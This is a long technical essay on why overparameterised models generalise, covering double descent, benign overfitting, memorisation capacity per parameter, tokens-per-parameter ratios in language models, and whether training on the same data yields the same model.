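In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's results for methods other than neural networks and questioned whether the model grows steadily more complex along the curve. In the decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. Once the tree fitted the data exactly, they added parameters by averaging several trees, which is known to reduce error. Each way of adding parameters produces an ordinary curve with one descent, and the second descent begins exactly where they switched from one to the other. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later.

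The switch is harder to see in linear models. Up to n features, where n is the number of training examples, each new feature gives the model another direction to fit. Beyond n, the smallest-weight solution still fits n directions, and extra features only improve the choice of those directions.

Curth and colleagues therefore propose counting effective parameters. In many methods, the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels. To get the count, they square these weights, add them up, multiply by the number of training examples and average the result over new inputs. For the two-parameter model above, the prediction at (1, 0) is −9 times the first label plus 10 times the second, which gives 2 × (81 + 100) = 362. With four parameters, the weights are about 0.03 and 0.49, and the count at that input is only 0.5. When they plotted error against effective parameters, the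 double-descent curves became roughly U-shaped, like the curve in textbooks.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends this count to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on new inputs. This suggests that the number of parameters is a bad measure of complexity once a model can fit its data in many ways, so the second descent, though real, is poor evidence that complexity has become harmless. Wilson reaches a similar conclusion using a different measure, the number of directions in parameter space that the data firmly determine, which rises up to the first exact fit and then falls.

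The peak may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as early stopping suppress it.

### Whether long training ends in memorisation

Chollet holds that training passes through a good fit on the way to memorisation. According to the publisher Manning's summary of his chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning*, improving the fit to the training data "will inevitably start hurting generalization after a while". The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nakkiran and colleagues make it possible to test this claim.

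On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping training early, even though the networks eventually fit every training label. On ImageNet without regularisation, accuracy on new photographs peaked at 63.2% and fell to 59.8% by the end of training, when the network had learned 99.5% of its training labels. Stopping at the peak would have gained over three points, but the final accuracy was still far above the roughly 0.1% that a network that had only memorised would score on a task with 1,000 classes.

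Nakkiran and colleagues found that the effect of longer training depends on the size of the network. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels deliberately wrong, and measured the error on new photographs. Small networks kept improving because they never came close to an exact fit. Medium-sized networks improved and then got worse, as Chollet describes. Large networks improved, got worse as they approached an exact fit, and then improved again. With 10% of the labels wrong, some large networks ended with a lower error than at their first low point, even though they had memorised thousands of wrong labels by then.

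This second improvement doesn't always happen either. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the error rises and falls again only when the share of wrong labels exceeds a critical level. Chollet's advice to watch the error on held-back examples is still sound, since nobody knows beforehand which case applies. But his claims that overfitting is inevitable and that a fully fitted network wouldn't generalise at all are too strong.

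### How weak directions absorb noise

Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model fits wrong labels exactly and still predicts well. The four-parameter model above did this by storing the labelling error of 0.1 in a weight on an input that is zero everywhere except at the mislabelled example, so the error had almost no effect on other predictions.

The extra inputs have to be weak. If their value is 1 instead of 0.32, the smallest-weight solution also uses them to store part of the true pattern. It still fits both training labels exactly, but it gives 1.62 for a new input at (1, 1), where the right answer is 2.

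Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this kind of storage succeeds. Suppose n examples vary strongly in k directions and weakly, by equal amounts, in R others, with R well above n. If the label noise has variance σ², fitting it exactly adds an error on new data of roughly

σ² (k/n + n/R),

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k quantities from n noisy examples. The second is the cost of storing the noise, which becomes small when there are many more weak directions than examples. With 1,000 examples and 10 strong directions, 2,000 weak directions give a total of 0.51σ², while a million give 0.011σ². In high dimensions, a new input has almost nothing in common with the particular combination of weak directions that stores any one label, so it hardly disturbs what is there.

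If the weak directions vary by unequal amounts λᵢ, R becomes an effective number, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². A few larger values among many tiny ones make this number small. The sum of the λᵢ must also be small compared with n, or the weak directions will fit part of the true pattern, as the inputs with value 1 did.

A model can overfit benignly and still depend heavily on individual training examples. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that replacing one example may change the fitted function noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. Such a change would barely show in the average error on new inputs from the same distribution, but it could show up on off-manifold inputs.

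Linear regression is the best-understood case. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), much less is known even about linear classifiers, let alone deep networks. Other models may not generalise as well. For example, a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies double descent in these models.

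### The conflict with low-dimensional data

Bartlett's result requires many more weak directions, in which the data vary only slightly, than training examples. Under the manifold hypothesis, however, data vary in few directions, weak or strong. In low dimensions, fitting noise exactly usually causes errors that more data does not remove.

Suppose the training inputs lie along a line, each with one of two labels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A learner that copies the label of the nearest example gives the wrong answer around each mislabelled example, up to halfway to its neighbours, so it gets about 10% of new inputs wrong. More data makes these stretches shorter but more numerous, so the share stays at 10%.

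Kernel methods are more sophisticated but have a similar problem. A kernel method places a bump of fixed shape on each training input and adds the bumps together, with heights that make the sum fit the labels. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018), Rakhlin and Zhai proved that with the pointed bumps of the Laplace kernel, the smallest exact fit to noisy data never converges to the true function as examples are added in a fixed dimension. Beaglehole and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a wide class of kernels in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022).

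Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, argue that smoothness is the deciding factor. In a fixed dimension, a learner can overfit benignly if and only if its surface is allowed to be steep enough. If each wrong label on the line above produced a spike a hundredth as wide as the gap between examples, the spikes would spoil only about 0.1% of new inputs. Haas and colleagues built kernels that combine a smooth curve with narrow spikes and showed that these learn as fast as any method can. Ordinary very wide networks with max(0, a) units can't overfit benignly in a fixed dimension, but adding small, rapid wiggles to the activation function lets them do so.

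The spikes are unnecessary in high dimensions. The points within half a radius of a ball's centre make up half of a line segment (a one-dimensional ball), but only about a millionth of the volume of a 20-dimensional ball. A gentle bump around a wrong label therefore affects very few new inputs.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all proofs of benign overfitting need the dimension of the data to be well above the number of examples, although it is often more realistic to assume that the dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows. ImageNet, for example, has over a million training photographs. Its estimated intrinsic dimension is 43, and even the 150,528 numbers that represent each photograph are fewer than the examples.

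### Ways out of the conflict

Some researchers keep the low dimension and change the learner. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a method that averages all the training labels, weighting each by 1/distanceᵝ. The weight becomes infinite at a training input, so the method fits every label exactly, with a spike at each example. In d dimensions, the number of examples at distance r grows as rᵈ⁻¹. If β is below d, the many distant examples outweigh the near ones and the predictions become useless. If β is above d, the nearest few examples dominate and some of their noise remains. At β = d, near and far examples balance, and the noise averages out as the number of examples grows.

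The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For points on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2. If the dimension is unknown, it is safer to guess high, since a β that is slightly too large does only moderate harm.

For neural networks, *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proposes a special choice of starting weights, so here too the starting point matters as well as the data. Networks trained in the usual way don't start from such weights, so this result can't explain why they generalise.

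Data might also have few dimensions for one purpose and many for another. The content of a photograph might vary in a few dozen ways that affect its label, while texture and sensor noise vary faintly in thousands of others. The diffusion method described earlier, which picks up very faint variation, found 596 dimensions in one class of clothing pictures. A network might learn the label from the directions in which the data varies strongly and use the weak ones to memorise wrong labels. It would also have to combine the weak directions nonlinearly to have enough for all its examples. If this explanation is right, removing the faint variation from the images should make wrong labels more harmful to a network that fits them exactly.

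The conflict may also be less serious than the theorems suggest, because they concern the limit of unlimited data. Benign overfitting requires the extra error from fitting noise to fall to zero in that limit, but a small permanent error would be acceptable in practice. The Laplace kernel can be used to estimate the size of this error. In d dimensions, the variances of the kernel's features fall off roughly as i^(−1−1/d). Putting these into Bartlett's formula gives an extra error that levels off at around σ²/d, ignoring constant factors. This is only a rough guide, since kernel features don't meet all the conditions of the theorem. It suggests that exact fitting adds an error about as large as the noise variance in one dimension, but only a few per cent of that variance in 43 dimensions. Although 43 is far smaller than 150,528, it may be enough to make overfitting mild.

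### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Spare parameters may have a further benefit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how steep a surface must be if it fits noisy labels. They measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of distance between inputs. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, with an error below the noise level by ε, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

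L ≥ ε √(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough for an exact fit, but a smooth exact fit needs about nd.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function that is never steep is nearly constant over almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states this assumption as a bound of 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²) on the chance that such a function differs from its average by more than t, where c is a constant. The chance that the function matches random errors in the labels of n examples is therefore small, roughly exp(−ndε²/L²) ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains about exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about ndε²/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

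The result depends heavily on which dimension one uses for d. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, so a smooth fit would need about 193 billion parameters with the ambient dimension of 150,528, but about 55 million with an intrinsic dimension of 43. If the photographs lie near a manifold, the intrinsic dimension is probably the better choice, because isoperimetry concerns how the inputs vary.

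Both figures indicate scale and are not real thresholds. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) calculates explicit constants for a version of the law. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee applies only from about 2.4 million examples, and the lower limit on steepness includes a factor of 1/512.

The law also gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed, extra hidden units did not reduce the slope in directions off the data subspace, because training never changed the weights that produced it.

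On low-dimensional data, a model that fits noisy labels exactly has to be steep somewhere, however many parameters it has. A million examples spread over a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.001 apart. If two neighbouring labels differ by 1 because of noise, any surface through both must have a slope of about 1,000. In a 43-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the typical gap is about 0.7, and a slope of 1.4 is enough. Making the spikes that fit noisy labels narrower improves the model's average accuracy, but a smaller change to an input can then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

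## Whether today's large models have parameters to spare

Nearly all the results about spare parameters concern models that fit their training data exactly. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers fit 50,000 photographs exactly after training on them many times. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens, most of them only about once, so it may never fit them exactly.

### Tokens per parameter

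A language model makes a prediction for every token in its training text, so each token puts at least one condition on the parameters. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. According to a summary by the software company Druva, the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the best balance is close to 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained at this "compute-optimal" ratio has about 20 times as many conditions as parameters.

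Many developers now use far more data per parameter than that ratio, partly because a small model is cheaper to run. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were being trained at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. The figures in the table come from Druva, Epoch AI's model database and two technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

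| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 2,400 |

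Epoch AI counts only active parameters, which gives some models more training tokens per parameter. The DeepSeek models and the largest K2-Horizon model are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, or one active parameter for every 670 training tokens. The total is the better count here because training adjusts all the blocks and any of them can store information. Even by that count, every model in the table has more training tokens than parameters.

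However, the number of tokens overstates how much the text constrains the model. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon training data are synthetic, and some of these are rewrites. A paraphrase of something the model already predicts well adds little further constraint.

### Why one pass seldom gives an exact fit

The same words can have different continuations in the training text, just as the same image can appear with two different labels. Some letters begin "Dear Sir" and others "Dear Madam", so no model can give both "Sir" and "Madam" a probability of one after "Dear". This matters less later in a document, where the preceding text is almost always unique and a large enough model could memorise what follows.

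Memorising text usually takes repetition, though. The 7B K2-Horizon model trained for 1.1 million steps, each averaging the gradient over about 20 million tokens. A sentence that occurs once in the corpus therefore contributes only a tiny part of the gradient in one step, and later steps can undo its effect. The model's loss on that sentence is also measured before the model has trained on it, so in a single pass without duplicates, the training loss measures how well the model predicts new text.

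*K2-Horizon* gives an indirect sign of how high this loss stays. Its developers set a program to alert them when the loss stayed above 0.95 for several steps. They chose that threshold to suit the run's normal range, which suggests that the normal loss was not near zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

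Tokens and parameters are different units, so comparing their numbers gives only a rough idea of whether a corpus would fit in a model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured both in bits. Their method uses the fact that if a model gives a token the probability p, a compression program can encode that token in log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make shorter files.

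The experiments began with random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a string takes 704. Random strings have no general pattern to learn, so a trained model can shorten a string's code only by memorising some of the string. If it shortens the code from 704 bits to 4, it has memorised 700 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised the small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision held no training data.

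Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter vary. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of roughly two and reports 2.9 in its own test, in which a transformer memorised a table of random numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 for small transformers that read four tokens at a time. The estimate of 3.6 came from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to models with billions is an extrapolation.

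If the figure carries over, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If memorising a token takes 2 bits beyond what a general knowledge of language can predict, the model could memorise 14.4 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion, but would then have no room left for grammar or arithmetic. On the same assumptions, a compute-optimal model could hold 9% of its corpus. GPT-3 could have held roughly all of its corpus, so "overparameterised" describes the language models of 2020 better than it describes most of their successors.

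A model with so little capacity can memorise only some of its training data. Memorising a passage lowers the loss each time the passage occurs, so memorising one that occurs a thousand times helps far more than memorising one that occurs once. We should therefore expect models to reproduce famous quotations and common facts word for word, even if they can reproduce almost no individual web pages.

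### Filled capacity and the start of generalisation

With real text, a model can predict a passage well without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model, often a larger one, that had trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the model being tested needs 120, they count the 80-bit difference as memorised. If the model being tested needs 210, they count none of it as memorised.

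Small training sets again led to memorisation. The loss on new text began to improve only when the training set held more information than the model could store, and Morris and colleagues place the peak of double descent at the same point. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages to complete. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage word for word. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on unseen passages. The researchers also fitted a formula based on capacity to small models, to predict how well an attacker could tell training passages from new ones. Its prediction for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was within about four percentage points of the measured result,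 which gives some support to the extrapolation to larger models.

But a lack of capacity can't be the only reason models generalise. Song and Ye trained transformers to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, a kind of clock arithmetic, using half of all possible pairs. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, yet they answered new pairs correctly as soon as they did the training pairs.

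Song and Ye explain this by speed. They timed how long each model took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers, and found that the number of passes through the data was about

12 · e^(11.1f),

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill. When the answers would fill half the capacity, memorising them takes about 3,100 passes. When they would fill a tenth, it takes about 37. A smaller model may therefore find the rule before it has had time to memorise. A larger one memorises first and discovers the rule later, a delay known as grokking. The size at which the two times cross predicted where grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

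Both explanations fit pretraining, where the corpus is far too big to memorise and the model sees it about once. They differ for small datasets, where a model may have room to memorise every example. Such a model doesn't need to save space, so if it still generalises, the reason must be speed or some other inductive bias.

### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 answers of 300 tokens each. That makes 1.5 million tokens, so the model has more than 5,000 parameters per token. At 2 bits per token, memorising all the answers takes 3 million bits, about a ten-thousandth of the model's capacity. Many different parameter settings will fit the answers almost exactly, and training on them several times may reach one of these settings.

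Experiments suggest that large models still have room to memorise new data after pretraining. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), pretrained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised random strings of about a thousand tokens. They memorised the strings just as fast when these were mixed with ordinary text, and their predictions of ordinary text improved at the same time.

Memorising a small dataset doesn't require adjusting all the parameters. *Memorization for Good* (2023) describes experiments in which training could change GPT-2's parameters only along a limited number of random directions. With 10,000 adjustable numbers, less than 0.01% of the model's parameter count, GPT-2 memorised messages of 3,000 tokens, though it needed 1,673 passes. With only 1,000, the pretrained model could still memorise messages efficiently, while a copy with random starting weights could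 not.

Arguments about spare parameters therefore apply more directly to fine-tuning than to pretraining. When many parameter settings fit the data, which one training reaches depends partly on where it starts, and fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model. As a result, the fine-tuned model's answers to questions unlike the 5,000 fine-tuning examples can depend more on the pretraining corpus than on those examples.

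Pretraining can still leave some of a model's behaviour undetermined. The ratio of tokens to parameters is an average over the whole corpus, which may contain millions of sentences about London and three about a particular village. Several models could predict the corpus equally well but give different answers about the village.

Fine-tuning datasets are not always small either. The 7B K2-Horizon model was trained on 250 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of demonstrations for the model to learn from. That is about 36 tokens per parameter, more than the compute-optimal ratio for pretraining. The 375B model used 330 billion tokens, or about 0.9 per parameter, few enough to fit within its estimated capacity. Whether a model has parameters to spare depends on the dataset as well as the stage of training.

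### Diffusion models that memorise late

Even a model with room to memorise all its training data may finish training before it does so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance from the nearest training image was, on average, less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

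A model with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs it had trained on. Copies of training images appeared later, after about 300 steps per photograph. So with 1,000 photographs, the model makes good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 photographs, it makes them until about 3 million steps.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on datasets of different sizes, using every photograph in every step, so that after a given number of steps all the models had seen each of their photographs equally often. The models with more photographs still memorised later, so the delay can't be explained just by a model seeing each photograph less often when the dataset is larger.

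Their explanation is that the function a diffusion model learns has a smooth part, which depends on faces in general, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual photographs. Networks learn smooth functions faster. In a simplified model they could solve, the error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the rate at which the network learns that pattern. If λ is 1 for a smooth pattern and 0.001 for a jagged one, then at t = 10 the error in the smooth pattern has almost vanished, while 99% of the error in the jagged one remains. Adding training images slows the learning of the jagged part but not of the smooth part.

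If the training set exceeds a certain number of images, which depends on the model, the model never memorises them because it can no longer represent the jagged function. With fewer images, training proceeds much as Chollet describes, and the model reaches a good fit before it memorises the data.

Training for 300 steps per photograph, with 512 images per step, means making about 150,000 passes through the data, whereas language models typically make about one pass through their pretraining corpus. The comparison is loose, because these networks had at most 16 million parameters and most of the experiments used plain gradient descent. With Adam, which is more common in practice, the networks reached both stages in far fewer steps.

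### Rules and facts in the same model

English speakers learn a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but they also have to memorise exceptions such as "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this combination mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule sets the label for most inputs, and a coin toss sets it for the remaining share ε. The learner isn't told which labels are random. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels, which represent facts.

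The learner can't distinguish these facts from the wrong labels in work on benign overfitting, but here forgetting them counts as a mistake. A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. If its weights match the rule perfectly, it gets only half the facts' random labels right, and adjusting the weights to fit more of them moves the weights away from the rule.

A kernel method, which acts like a network with unlimited fixed features, can manage both. Its linear part, of strength μ₁, can carry the rule, and its nonlinear part, of strength μ★, can store the facts, much as the weak directions stored noise in the previous section. For models trained with the square loss, Farné and colleagues found that the best balance is

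μ★/μ₁ = √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The two parts should be about equally strong if 10% of the labels are facts, but the nonlinear part should be 2.3 times as strong as the other if half are. In one case with 10% facts, a model with the best balance recalled every fact and misclassified 20.8% of new inputs, while the best possible learner of the rule would misclassify 20.1%. The relative gap widens with more data, because quadrupling an already large dataset halves the kernel method's error but would quarter that of the best possible learner.

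Farné and colleagues then tried networks that learn their own features. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, using correctly labelled photographs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars. After training each network, they froze its features and refitted the last layer with penalties of different strengths. With random features, the last layer that did best on new photographs of cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With the features learned by a four-layer convolutional network, the last layer that did best on new photographs also got every car label right.

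Cars look different from cats and dogs, which may make it easier to keep the facts from disturbing the rule. Mislabelling some of the cats would be a harder test, and closer to the case of irregular verbs, which look like regular ones. The experiment also doesn't explain how training produces features that serve both purposes. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* analyses when a transformer can store rare facts exactly and still apply the rule as well as possible. In the paper's minimal transformer, one part of the internal state carries the rule, and a separate part varies independently of it.

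## Whether the same data produce the same model

Many different models often fit the training data exactly, but training might still produce much the same one every time. Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, presents this as a dispute over whether deep learning is regular or chaotic. It is regular if a model follows from its architecture and training data by principles that people can learn in advance, and chaotic if the result depends so much on the exact path of gradient descent that two runs can produce very different models. Davis thinks either view would have seemed reasonable in 2006, but that experiments since then favour regularity.

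Davis was objecting to an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the fourth chapter, they suggest that a powerful AI's preferences may be so sensitive to its training that a second attempt would produce different ones. Davis distrusts the step from "many different AIs could do well in training" to "nobody can tell which one we would get" because it leaves out inductive bias. He adds that if training were that unpredictable, it would be puzzling that companies can already shape language models using ratings from other models.

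Davis doesn't conclude that powerful AI would be safe. A regular process can produce the same unwanted result every time if developers choose the wrong data. One of his critics added that several simple functions may fit the same data, so a bias towards simplicity need not favour the one the developers intended. The dispute is about whether training on the same data gives the same result, not whether that result is desirable. "The same result" could mean the same parameters, the same individual answers or only the same average accuracy.

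### Separate photographs, nearly identical faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on 80-by-80-pixel photographs of faces. The two models in a pair shared no photographs, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates. They then gave both models the same image of pure noise and had each turn it into a face.

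With up to 100 training photographs each, the two models reproduced their own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 each, they produced distorted versions of those images. With 100,000 each, they turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which resembled each other more than anything in either training set. Models trained on photographs of bedrooms gave a similar result, in one case with only 20,000 pictures each.

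These models were trained on data from the same source but shared no examples, so the result is stronger than agreement between two runs on one dataset. It also supports, with measurements, Betker's observation that different image generators end up producing the same images. But for one starting image, the two models' paths separated about halfway through and ended at different faces.

The models also shared an inductive bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues took 100,000 photographs of faces and shuffled the pixels of each in the same random way. No information is lost, because anyone who knows the shuffle can undo it. But a network trained on the shuffled images was much worse at removing noise, presumably because convolutional layers work best when neighbouring pixels are related. So the data alone can't explain why two convolutional networks agree.

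Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to simple statistics. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and compared them with a linear denoiser. This uses only the average image and the covariance, which records how the pixels vary together. In a direction in which the data have variance λ, it keeps a fraction

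λ / (λ + σ²)

of the noisy image's deviation from the average, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose λ is 9 in one set of faces and 9.1 in the other. With σ² = 1, the fractions are 0.900 and 0.901. Two large random samples therefore give almost the same linear denoiser, and its images already look similar to those of the neural networks.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the photographs so that the two sets had different averages or variances. Models trained on these sets agreed much less. Images closer to the linear prediction were also more consistent between models, but the correlation was only 0.24, so simple statistics are not the whole explanation.

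### Similar routes to different accuracy

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, followed a much wider range of networks as they learned CIFAR-10. They used 2,296 setups, which differed in architecture, size, optimiser, other training settings and starting weights, and saved 151,407 models from various points in training. They then compared the models' predictions. If two models give an image the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ for each label i, the distance between them on that image is

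−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ).

Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog". If one model gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and another gives it 80%, the distance between the models on that image is 0.01. If the second model gives it 10% instead, the distance is 0.51. Mao and colleagues averaged this distance over all the images.

With 50,000 training images and ten labels, a model's predictions are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. A three-dimensional map still captured 76% of the structure in the distances between models, and 63% for test images. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the same path as the others after switching to the true labels. The "manifold" in the paper's title refers to this thin region of predictions, not the region the images occupy.

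Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because most networks start by giving every label about the same probability and training moves them all towards the correct labels. But they could have taken very different routes along the way, for instance by learning the images in different orders.

Architecture affected the route most, followed by the optimiser, and starting weights had little effect. The median fully connected network misclassified 39.7% of test images, against 9.6% for a large residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers), although their training errors were only 1.5% and 0.0%. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes. This counts as regular in Davis's sense, because he includes architecture among the causes, but it is further evidence that the data alone don't determine the model.

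### Paths and barriers between finished networks

Davis also cites a 2018 experiment in which Felix Draxler and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and looked for paths through parameter space from one trained network to another. They started with a chain of intermediate networks and repeatedly adjusted these to lower their loss while keeping the chain connected. Loss stayed low and almost constant along the curved paths they found, so separate training runs had not ended in isolated valleys.

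Two networks joined by a low-loss path can still behave differently. In the earlier example with one training point, the settings with w₁ + w₂ = 2 form a path of zero loss, but the prediction at (1, 0) changes along it.

Straight paths, by contrast, can run into higher loss, even between networks that started almost identical. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a residual network, slightly changed one, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same images in the same order. They then measured the barrier between the trained networks, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends. Changing a single weight before training was enough to create a barrier. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

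A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently either. In the model f(x) = uvx, trained on the input 1 with target 1, the settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the midpoint between them, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input and so misses the target. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried reordering the units of one network to match the other's, but the barriers remained. The networks' internal activity also differed, which suggests that they had learned different functions.

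Pretrained networks were far more stable, though more pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, fine-tuning a BERT model was least stable when it started from the last of three pretraining checkpoints, at two million steps. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

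Networks with different parameters could still represent data in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. They expect this to happen across architectures, and even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Their main reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same world.

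Huh and colleagues tested the idea by comparing neighbours. For each of about a thousand captioned pictures, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten whose captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many pictures appeared in both lists. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap between the highest score and perfect agreement was noise.

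In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested a stronger version of the hypothesis on models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers. They developed a way to translate one model's lists into another's without using any passage encoded by both. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's actual lists, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. This could hardly work if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But these models all learned from text, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether vision and language models converge.

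Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić criticised the measurements in 2026, showing that common similarity scores can rise simply because networks become wider or deeper. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Vision and language models still had the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only these local relationships converge.

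Two models could agree completely about neighbours and still behave differently. For example, two assistants could represent a request in the same way, but one could comply and the other refuse because they were later trained to respond to it differently.

### Equal scores on the test, different rules beyond it

R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same examples, but in a different order and with different starting weights in the small classifier on top. On ordinary held-out examples, the 100 models were almost equally good, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%.

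The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that labels a pair "follows" whenever the two sentences use the same words gets all of these wrong. This shortcut works well on the training data, which contain few counterexamples, so training could produce a model that relies on it heavily or one that also uses word order.

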